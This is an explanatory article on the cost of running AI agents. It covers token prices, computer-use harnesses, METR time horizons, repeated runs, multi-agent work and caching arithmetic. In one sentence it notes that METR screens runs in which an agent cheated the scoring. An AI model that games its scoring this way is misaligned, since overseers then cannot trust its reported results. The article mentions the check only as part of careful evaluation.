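# The economics of running AI agents as workers: inference compute, computer-use agents and software engineering jobs

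## How computation becomes paid work

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to write software, fill in forms, search records and do other work they would otherwise pay people to do. Each attempt takes time on expensive chips, and somebody pays for that time even if the attempt fails. Whether an agent is worth using depends on what the computation costs, how often it produces usable work, how long a person needs to check that work, and what a person would charge to do the job instead.

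### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for combining them. In training, the developer adjusts the parameters over a long period using a huge body of text and other data. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which chips combine the parameters with the user's input to produce an output. Inference compute is the computation used for inference.

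Models read and write tokens, which are units of text or image data. A short English word is often a single token, and a longer one may be several. A model writes its output one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing for AI, guessed that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, has between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters active for each token. It counted two arithmetic operations per active parameter, which gives 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. A thousand tokens, or a page or two of text, would then take at least 100 trillion operations.

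An ordinary program such as a spreadsheet, by contrast, costs a great deal to write, but another copy costs almost nothing, and adding up a column takes very little work from the user's own computer. A model's parameters are also cheap to copy, but running them is expensive, and twice as much output takes roughly twice as much computation. The developer therefore keeps paying for every use after it has paid for training. The same group estimates that in 2025 OpenAI devoted about 44% of its computing capacity to inference, the equivalent of some 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the rest to training and experiments.

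For years developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose as it wrote more. Other developers soon released similar models. Spending more each time a model is used became a main way to get better results, and customers took over part of the decision about how much to spend. With current models, they can adjust a setting for reasoning effort, which is one of several ways to buy more computation for a task.

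### What a token costs

Developers quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input, cached input and output. Input is everything the model reads, including instructions, documents, screenshots and the record of earlier steps. Output is everything it writes, including reasoning the customer may never read. Google Cloud, for example, charges a single rate for "response and reasoning". Output costs more than input largely because chips can process a long input all at once but must generate output one token at a time.

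As of early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two American laboratories with the strongest models, charge the same prices as each other for input and output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Google charges half as much for Gemini 4 Carbon, and a promotion halved that price again until the end of November.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
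|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

*Standard list prices in US dollars per million tokens.*

The middle column matters more for agents than for single chatbot questions. A model has no memory of its own between requests, so the agent's software normally resends much of the history at each step of a task. The provider can store the results of processing the repeated part and charge less for reusing them. The reduced rate is a twentieth of the normal rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2.

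To find the charge for a request, OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by its rate and adds the three amounts. Suppose that one step of a task sends GPT-6.2 Astra 50,000 tokens, of which 45,000 are already in the cache, and that the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. The 5,000 new tokens cost 4 cents, the cached ones 1.8 cents and the reply 4 cents, or 9.8 cents altogether. With no cache the same step would cost 44 cents. (The sum leaves out a complication. OpenAI has a higher rate, $10 per million, for text that it stores for thirty minutes of reuse.)

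These are list prices, which can differ from both the provider's costs and what a given customer pays. Large customers negotiate discounts, and prices also vary with speed. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's rates for eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off for those that can wait eight hours. Anthropic charges double for a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times faster.

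The price per token also doesn't determine the cost of a task. Raising a model's reasoning effort doesn't change that price, but it can change how many tokens the model uses. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high" effort and 88.71 cents at "max". The older GPT-6 Astra has higher list prices, $10 for input and $50 for output, yet its drawing at "max" cost 63.21 cents. One drawing per setting is weak evidence about average costs, but it shows that a lower price per token can come with a larger bill.

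### Agents, harnesses and computer use

A model on its own only turns input into output. To file an expense claim, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness runs a loop, passing the model's decisions to a computer and bringing back the results.

For example, an employee might have a photograph of an $84 train receipt and want the money back. The employee types a one-line instruction, and the harness sends it to the model with a list of the available actions and a picture of the screen, which shows the company's expenses website. The model replies with an action, perhaps a click on "New claim". The harness performs the click, takes another picture and sends it to the model with a record of the steps so far. Over the next dozen or so steps, the model reads the amount off the receipt, types it in, picks a category from a menu,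 attaches the photograph and presses "Submit". When the confirmation page appears, the model reports that it has finished and the harness ends the loop. This whole process is one run, meaning a single attempt by an agent at a single task.

An agent that works in this way, operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, is a computer-use agent. Many such agents also write code or query a website's underlying data when that is quicker. The survey by Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, reserves the narrower name "GUI agent" for those that work mainly through a graphical user interface, and writes the loop as

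aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t (a screenshot, or a text description of the page's structure), mₜ is what it has kept from earlier steps, and aₜ is the next action. π is the rule, in practice the model, that assigns a probability to each possible action, and ~ means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities.

Because the agent samples its actions, two runs on the same receipt can go differently, and one may succeed where the other fails. A buyer therefore needs to know the completion rate, the share of runs that finish the whole task correctly. Screen work can fail in many ways. Bai and colleagues point out that the agent has to find the right button among many, work from a partial view of the system, keep track of what it has already done and recover when an action has no effect. If it files the train fare under "Meals"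 at the fifth step, the claim will be wrong even if every remaining step goes perfectly.

Each turn of the loop is a separate paid request. Google Cloud, for example, bills its computer-use tool by the model's input and output tokens, so every screenshot adds to the cost of the run.

### The time horizon

An expense claim takes a person a few minutes, while other jobs take days, so a buyer wants to know how large a job an agent can manage. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) repeats the original definition, which is the length of task that a model can complete on its own with 50% probability, where length means the time human professionals need.

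METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which begins by establishing how long people take to complete tasks. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. This gives less weight to a few very slow attempts than the ordinary average, which would be about 25% higher according to METR (2026). For the remaining tasks, it uses expert estimates or times from quality tests.

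Then come the agents. METR chooses a harness for the model by trying it on a small separate set of tasks, launches six independent runs on each task of the main set, and looks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

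P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks grow longer. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR reads off an 80% horizon from the same curve, and it is always shorter. If β were 1, for instance, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

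A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. The human times come from professionals who were new to the project, and someone who already knew the system might need far less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much office work lacks, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. An agent with a four-hour horizon in programming may have a very different horizon in bookkeeping. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

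GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help with the tasks it always failed. A company that can tell in advance which of its jobs resemble the tasks it always completed could get much more reliable work from the model than the 50% figure suggests.

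### When a run is worth buying

In Epoch AI's GPT-5 example, an engineer earns $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging. The model needs 100,000 to a million tokens for the same job, which costs $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. This comparison assumes that the model succeeds and leaves out the cost of having a person check its work.

A fuller test multiplies the chance of success by the value of the result and asks whether the product exceeds everything that the attempt costs:

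p × V > C + K + M

In this formula, p is the chance that the run produces a correct result, V is what that result is worth to the buyer, C is the cost of the run, K is the cost of checking it, and M is the expected cost of mistakes that get past the check.

Suppose filing the train claim by hand takes an employee ten minutes, and the employee's time costs the company $1 a minute. A finished claim is then worth $10 in saved labour. If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs, the left-hand side is $8. Each run costs 50 cents, and checking the claim takes the employee two minutes, or $2. One run in fifty leaves an error that the employee misses and that costs $25 to fix later, which adds an average of 50 cents per run. The total cost is $3, so the company gains $5 per run on average. With the other figures unchanged, the agent would break even at a success rate of only 30%.

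Small changes to the job can make the run no longer worth buying. If the employee must compare every entry with a stack of receipts and the check takes eight minutes, costs rise to $9. Even if computation were free, checking and mistakes would cost $8.50, more than the $8 benefit. If the check still takes two minutes but the task is to pay a supplier, an error that slips through might cost $2,000. At one such error in fifty runs, these errors would cost $40 per run on average, five times the benefit. The agent would be worth using only if undetected errors occurred in fewer than about one run in 360.

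This is why METR warns that a 50% time horizon does not mean that people can delegate every task shorter than it. Some tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to spot need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them pays. METR adds that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human labour. In the formula, p can therefore rise without a proportional fall in K.

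The same test applies to any extra computation. If a higher effort setting added 77 cents to the cost of the train claim (the cost difference between Willison's "high" and "max" drawings), it would have to raise the chance of success by 7.7 percentage points to break even on a $10 result. For a $1,000 result, an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

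## Choosing how much computation to buy for a task

To use that break-even rule, a buyer needs to know how much the chance of success rises with spending. The increase depends on the task and on how the agent uses the extra tokens. A buyer can let the model reason longer before it answers, let the agent take more actions, start several runs and keep one result, or have several agents divide the work.

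### Longer reasoning

The simplest change is to raise the reasoning effort, which lets the model try a second method or catch a mistake before it answers or acts. This helps most when the model already has all the facts and the hard part is combining them, as in a mathematics problem or a difficult bug.

Each further gain takes more computation than the last. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined how the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model of early 2025, varied with the number of output tokens it used on hard mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by the same amount each time the number of tokens was multiplied by the same factor. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 20 percentage points, for example, adding another 20 means going from 10,000 to 100,000.

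Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones. On HealthBench, where models answer medical questions without tools and a grader applies physicians' criteria, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average. Models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points, partly because the models could submit more than one answer.

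### More actions in one run

An agent with a larger budget can also do more work, such as opening another file, running another test, or fixing an earlier step. Long jobs need a larger budget at any level of reasoning effort, because a run that hits its token limit halfway through fails even if every step so far was right.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents solved more hacking exercises when they had larger token budgets. In its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), agents could use up to 50 million tokens per run, and the harness summarised older steps so that the history still fitted into the model's input. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with a budget between 10 million and 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

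Success in these tests rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. That gives a simple rule for when to stop. Doubling a budget of C dollars costs another C dollars, so it pays if

b × V > C

where b is the gain in the chance of success per doubling and V is the value of the result. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5% success with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. For a result worth $100, doubling would then pay only while the current budget is below $5.40. For a result worth $1,000, it would pay up to $54. The right budget grows roughly in proportion to what the result is worth.

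At high budgets, extra tokens helped less on software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real codebases. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of jobs done by typing commands, going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points. Most of the improvement came at lower budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports an improvement of about 25% on these two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

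*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed team at the Chinese company ByteDance, tested agents on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts' recorded work averaged 57 hours per task. Five models each made three 12-hour runs at every task. During a run, the agent could test its work freely and submit versions to a hidden judge, which returned scores or comments. The researchers tracked the best score so far on a scale from 0 to 100.

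Averaged over all the tasks, the scores closely followed a "log-sigmoid" curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score after time t, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. METR fits the same S-shape to success rates, except that this curve rises with the agent's working time instead of falling with task length. The formula explained at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average curve. Other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, so the evidence supports the general shape more than this exact equation.

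ByteDance's explanation is that progress depends both on what the agent has already finished and on what remains. If x is the share of the attainable score reached so far, then

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

The agent has little to build on early on, when x is small, and little left to gain near the end, when 1 − x is small. Solving the equation gives the curve above.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
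|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

*Average best score on EdgeBench's 134 tasks.*

Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when its time doubled from two hours to four, and another 4.1 when it doubled from four to eight. Whether the later points are worth paying for depends on the job. Each small improvement to a delivery schedule has some value, but a half-finished accounting system may have none.

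The smooth curve is also an average, and single runs are much rougher. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to recreate a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, which rose in jumps from 42.8 to 67.0. A company with hundreds of similar jobs could use the curve to set a time limit, because a fit to the first six and a half hours predicted the average over the remaining hours to within about a point. For a single job, it is much harder to tell whether a stalled score will jump again or has stopped improving. EdgeBench also leaves out tasks that depend on operating a graphical interface, so evidence about screen work has to come from benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0.

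Long runs eventually become poor value. AISI and the security company Irregular found that the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, first fell as budgets grew and then rose. It is high at tiny budgets because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again at huge ones because much of the money goes on runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

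A larger budget can be the better choice even when it raises the cost per completed task. Suppose that $5 runs succeed 30% of the time and $10 runs succeed 45% of the time. The cost per completed task is $16.67 with $5 runs and $22.22 with $10 runs. If the agent can try a job worth $100 only once, the $10 run is still better, with an expected gain of $35 against $25. If the buyer can spot a failure and try again, the $5 runs may be better.

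### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the outcome of one attempt tells us nothing about the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the kth run adds p(1 − p)^(k−1) to the chance of success, because it helps only if it succeeds and the other k − 1 fail. A buyer who starts all the runs at once should include a kth run only if this increase, multiplied by the value of the result, exceeds the price of a run.

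Take a result worth $100, runs that cost $5 each and a 30% chance of success per run.

| Runs bought | Chance of at least one success | Value added by the last run | Expected gain after paying for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | $30.00 | $25.00 |
| 2 | 51.0% | $21.00 | $41.00 |
| 3 | 65.7% | $14.70 | $50.70 |
| 4 | 76.0% | $10.29 | $55.99 |
| 5 | 83.2% | $7.20 | $58.19 |
| 6 | 88.2% | $5.04 | $58.24 |
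| 7 | 91.8% | $3.53 | $56.76 |

The buyer should stop at six runs, because the sixth costs $5 and adds $5.04 in value, while the seventh costs the same and adds only $3.53. If checking each result cost even $1, the buyer should stop at five.

Buying the runs one after another is cheaper if the buyer can wait. The buyer checks each result before paying for another run and stops at the first success. On average this takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, runs, which cost $16.67 and leave a gain of $83.33. Starting six runs together gets an answer in the time of one run, but the expected gain is about $25 lower.

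Researchers studied repeated sampling heavily in 2024, before reasoning models were common. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* reproduces curves from that period for small open models such as Llama, Gemma and Pythia on mathematics and programming problems. Even these weak models solved far more problems when given many tries. With the number of tries on a logarithmic scale, the curves were S-shaped overall, with a middle section that looked straight, so such a chart alone isn't enough to tell better reasoning from brute force.

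### Why real attempts add less than the formula predicts

Attempts by the same model at the same task are rarely independent. They start from the same parameters, instructions and files, so a misunderstanding in one run is likely to recur in the next. In an extreme case, the GPT-5 results described earlier, the model always succeeded on about a third of the medium-length tasks and always failed on another third.

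Suppose the average success rate in the example is still 30%, but half of the jobs have a 60% chance of success per run, the other half have no chance, and the buyer can't tell which is which. Six runs now produce at least one success about 50% of the time, instead of the 88% the formula predicted, and the expected gain falls from $58.24 to $19.80. The buyer should buy only two runs, because a third would add $4.80 in expected value, less than the run costs. Variation of this kind always lowers the return on extra attempts, because some are wasted on jobs the agent can't do and others on jobs it would have done anyway.

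McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro, the single run solved 67.3% of tasks and the ten runs solved 70.1%. If each run had an independent 30% chance of solving each task, ten runs would have solved 97%. In a related test, the models could keep submitting answers within one run and learned after each submission whether it was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks they never solved, they almost always ended up submitting essentially the same answer repeatedly, with plenty of budget left.

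Splitting the budget across short runs helped much more on questions that needed no tools or files. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised the share solved from 41.7% to 60.6%. Starting over repeats little work on such questions, whereas an agent in a large codebase has to use a good part of each run finding its way around. Ten short runs began to outperform one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on the exam questions, but only at 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro.

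Restarting also discards whatever the agent has learned. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours and 36.1 when researchers kept the best of six separate two-hour runs. These tasks reward gradual improvement and give the agent regular feedback, which favours the single run. A buyer has more reason to restart when an early mistake is hard to undo.

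### Recognising the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but the buyer still has to identify it. If nobody can tell the six results in the $100 example apart and the buyer picks one at random, the chance of success falls back to 30%. The result is then worth $30 on average and the runs cost $30, so the buyer gains nothing on average, whereas a single $5 run would have gained $25.

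For some tasks, a program can choose among the results of several runs. It can test code and pick a version that passes, though a bad change can pass weak tests. Without such tests, the buyer can pay for a person or another model to compare the results, or take the most common answer. The most common answer is usually right if the wrong answers differ from one another. But if 30% of runs give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, adding runs makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

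Knowing which answers are wrong also helps the agent during a run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly, with and without being told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16.0 points against 12.7, perhaps because an agent can already learn a lot by running its code. Even the lower figures overstate the gain a buyer would see, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, while a buyer would have to know which one to use.

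### Agents that divide the work

Several agents can also share one task. In OpenAI's arrangement, a lead agent divides the job among other agents and combines their results. This suits work whose parts are independent, such as searching fifty websites or looking for flaws in separate sections of a program.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares one agent with four on three benchmarks. The four-agent setting, called "ultra", uses more tokens in exchange for higher scores and shorter waits.

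| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs done by typing commands | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Demonstrating security flaws in complex software | 71.2% | 74.3% |

OpenAI also tried sixteen agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro and again got better results in less time, according to its charts. Using four agents raises scores by only a small number of percentage points, but on Terminal-Bench this removes more than a quarter of the remaining failures. If a task is worth $100, a gain of 3.1 points is worth $3.10, so the three extra agents must cost less than that in total unless the time they save is also valuable.

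Work that has to happen in order limits the time that extra agents can save. If half of a job can't be divided, four agents need at least 62.5% of the time one agent needs, and sixteen need at least 53%. Dividing a job can also introduce new errors. For example, one agent might change the format of the dates in a customer database while another writes a report that relies on the old format. Each agent's work looks correct on its own, but the two don't work together. The lead agent has to catch such errors, and every token it reads from the other agents' reports adds to the bill.

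The largest known example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used an unreleased model to show that the equations can break down. The successful group of about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Credit remains in dispute because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing related, unpublished work.

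OpenAI coordinated the 10,000 agents rather than running them as independent attempts. It asked some groups to prove that solutions to the equations are always well behaved and others to prove that they aren't, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. When nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Staff also collected the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the rest.

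Spending on this scale made sense because there was a cheap way to recognise success. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the original question, but they didn't have to judge the agents' 2.7 million messages.

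The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens for this problem, which would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price. Willison used the same method to calculate a cost of $15 million for the 300 billion tokens written for all the problems in the effort. Neither figure includes input tokens, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run. Company executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

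### Newer models can use larger budgets

Older agents often got stuck early, so extra tokens helped little. AISI noticed that models released from November 2025 onwards kept making progress on security tasks with 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Its follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect with 80% time horizons. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The horizon also grew about 60% faster from one model to the next at the higher limit.

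A fixed limit hides this progress because it cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's data on security and software tasks, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

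*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. These findings would fit together if newer models mainly keep working productively for longer. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefited less from splitting a budget into separate attempts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, although the test had only twelve problems.

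### How much recent progress comes from spending more

If models improve mainly by using more tokens, every improvement raises the cost of each task. Ord argues that this is largely what happened when developers began training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of extra tokens recurs with every use.

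To separate the effect of better training from that of longer reasoning, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he believes it was developed from. He first estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do with only as many tokens as the earlier model used. Any improvement at that point must come from better training, and he attributed the rest to longer reasoning. On hard mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points, and longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens, added 28, or 82% of the gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a set of graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock mathematics competition.

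These percentages come from one pair of models made by one company, at the start of the shift to reasoning models. We can't infer from them how much of the progress up to late 2026 came from the same source. Ord also assumed that gains from scaling up the earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, had stalled.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that spending per task may rise simply because the tasks are larger. If last year's model did a one-hour job for $2 and this year's does a ten-hour job for $20, spending per task has risen tenfold, but the agent still costs the same fraction of what a person would. Ord's worry applies only where the agent's cost rises faster than the person's. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't raise agents' costs relative to people's, but its charts illustrate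 the distinction with invented data, so they can't confirm this.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, but doubts that the cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models catch up with larger ones, models learn to reason more briefly and chips improve.

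Ord (2025) also argues, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, that more reinforcement learning does little to improve answers of a fixed length. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI's reply points out that he read the slopes behind this estimate off OpenAI charts with few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods could change those slopes.

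If costs fell at the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. A buyer who can wait may do better to postpone a marginal job than to pay for the highest effort setting today. But the estimate rests mostly on benchmarks, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to perform better on benchmarks than in other work.

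## Working out the cost of one computer-use run

Choosing a budget requires knowing what a run costs, and for a computer-use agent that is hard to estimate from a price list. The harness usually resends earlier screenshots at each step, so a run with four times as many steps can cost far more than four times as much.

### One cycle and its bill

The agent needs a computer with a browser to file the train claim. Companies usually rent it a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop, from a cloud provider. Each cycle of the agent's loop adds to both the rent and the token bill.

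| Stage | What happens | What the company pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The harness takes a picture of the screen | Machine time |
| Convert | The provider turns the picture into tokens and adds them to the instructions and history | Input tokens, some at the cached rate |
| Reason | The model works out what to do and writes an action | Output tokens, including reasoning |
| Act | The harness clicks or types | Machine time |
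| Wait | The harness gives the program time to respond | Machine time |

The company also pays for the machine while it sits idle and the model reasons.

A model divides a picture into small squares and turns each one into a token. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screenshot at roughly 2,000 tokens for the open model they used. On a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen, that is about one token for every 32-by-32-pixel square. A harness can send a text description of the page instead, but text doesn't always use fewer tokens. Bai and colleagues report that the raw structure of a real web page can reach 800,000 tokens.

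Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed the other stages in the standard software for OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. A click took about 2.5 seconds from the command to the next screenshot. Sending and performing the click took 0.2 seconds and capturing the screen took 0.3. The other two seconds were a fixed pause to let a menu open or a page load.

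The same team measured complete runs on 50 OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra at low effort took about six cycles and 90 seconds per task, and its model calls cost 53 cents on average. It wrote 1,579 tokens per task, including reasoning, which would cost 8 cents at its list price of $50 per million. That leaves 45 cents, or 85% of the cost, for input.

These costs exclude the virtual machine. At an illustrative rent of 10 cents an hour, it would add a quarter of a cent to a 90-second run, which is negligible next to 53 cents. But it would add almost a fifth to the cost of a very cheap model like OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost 1.1 cents and took 74 seconds per task at low effort.

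### Why long runs are expensive

Suppose that each step adds s tokens to the history, mostly from a new screenshot, and that the harness never drops anything. The model reads s tokens at the first step, 2s at the second and Ns at the Nth. Over N steps it reads

s + 2s + … + Ns = s·N(N+1)/2

With s = 2,000 tokens added per step and N = 50 steps, the run uses 2.55 million input tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, this input costs $12.75.

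Prompt caching removes most of that cost. If re-read tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 100,000 new tokens cost 50 cents and the 2.45 million re-read tokens cost about $1.23, or $1.73 altogether.

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 156,000 | $0.78 | $0.19 |
| 25 | 650,000 | $3.25 | $0.55 |
| 50 | 2,550,000 | $12.75 | $1.73 |
| 100 | 10,100,000 | $50.50 | $5.95 |

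*Input cost at 2,000 new tokens per step, $5 per million tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens. Output and any charge for writing the cache are extra.*

Caching makes long runs much cheaper, but their cost still grows faster than their length. Doubling a run from 50 steps to 100 roughly quadruples the cost without caching and multiplies it by 3.4 with caching. If cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price, re-reading old material costs more than reading new material once a run passes 1 + 2/c steps. That threshold is 21 steps at a tenth of the normal price, 41 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of a twentieth and 81 at Claude Fable 5.2's rate of a fortieth. At list prices, the input for the 50-step run would cost $1.78 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.29 on Claude Fable 5.2 with caching, compared with $20.40 on either model without it.

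A provider can reuse its stored work only if the new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. If a harness puts the current time at the top of its instructions, for example, every token after it counts as new. The provider also deletes stored work after a while, so the next request after a long pause may be charged at full price.

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, tracked the cost of GTA1, an open-source agent from 2025, during a task in a code editor. The running total rose roughly with the square of the number of steps, as the formula predicts, so mistakes late in a run are especially expensive. In another of their tests, GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine in a browser. Its planning model correctly called for scrolling through a list on the settings page, but the separate model that locates positions on the screen kept pointing at the browser's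 tabs. This loop lasted 18 steps and 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The agent eventually reached its limit of 100 steps and failed.

### How many old screenshots to keep

A harness can slow the growth of the history by keeping only the last few screenshots and a text record of earlier actions. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the developers' recommended defaults as up to ten screenshots for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, five for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and three for ByteDance's Seed-1.8.

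If the harness keeps k screenshots, the model reads

s·[k(k+1)/2 + k(N − k)]

tokens over N steps, ignoring the text record. This grows in proportion to N once the run is longer than k steps. In the 50-step example, a limit of three brings the total down to 294,000 tokens, which cost $1.47 at the full price. A limit of ten gives 910,000 tokens and a cost of $4.55.

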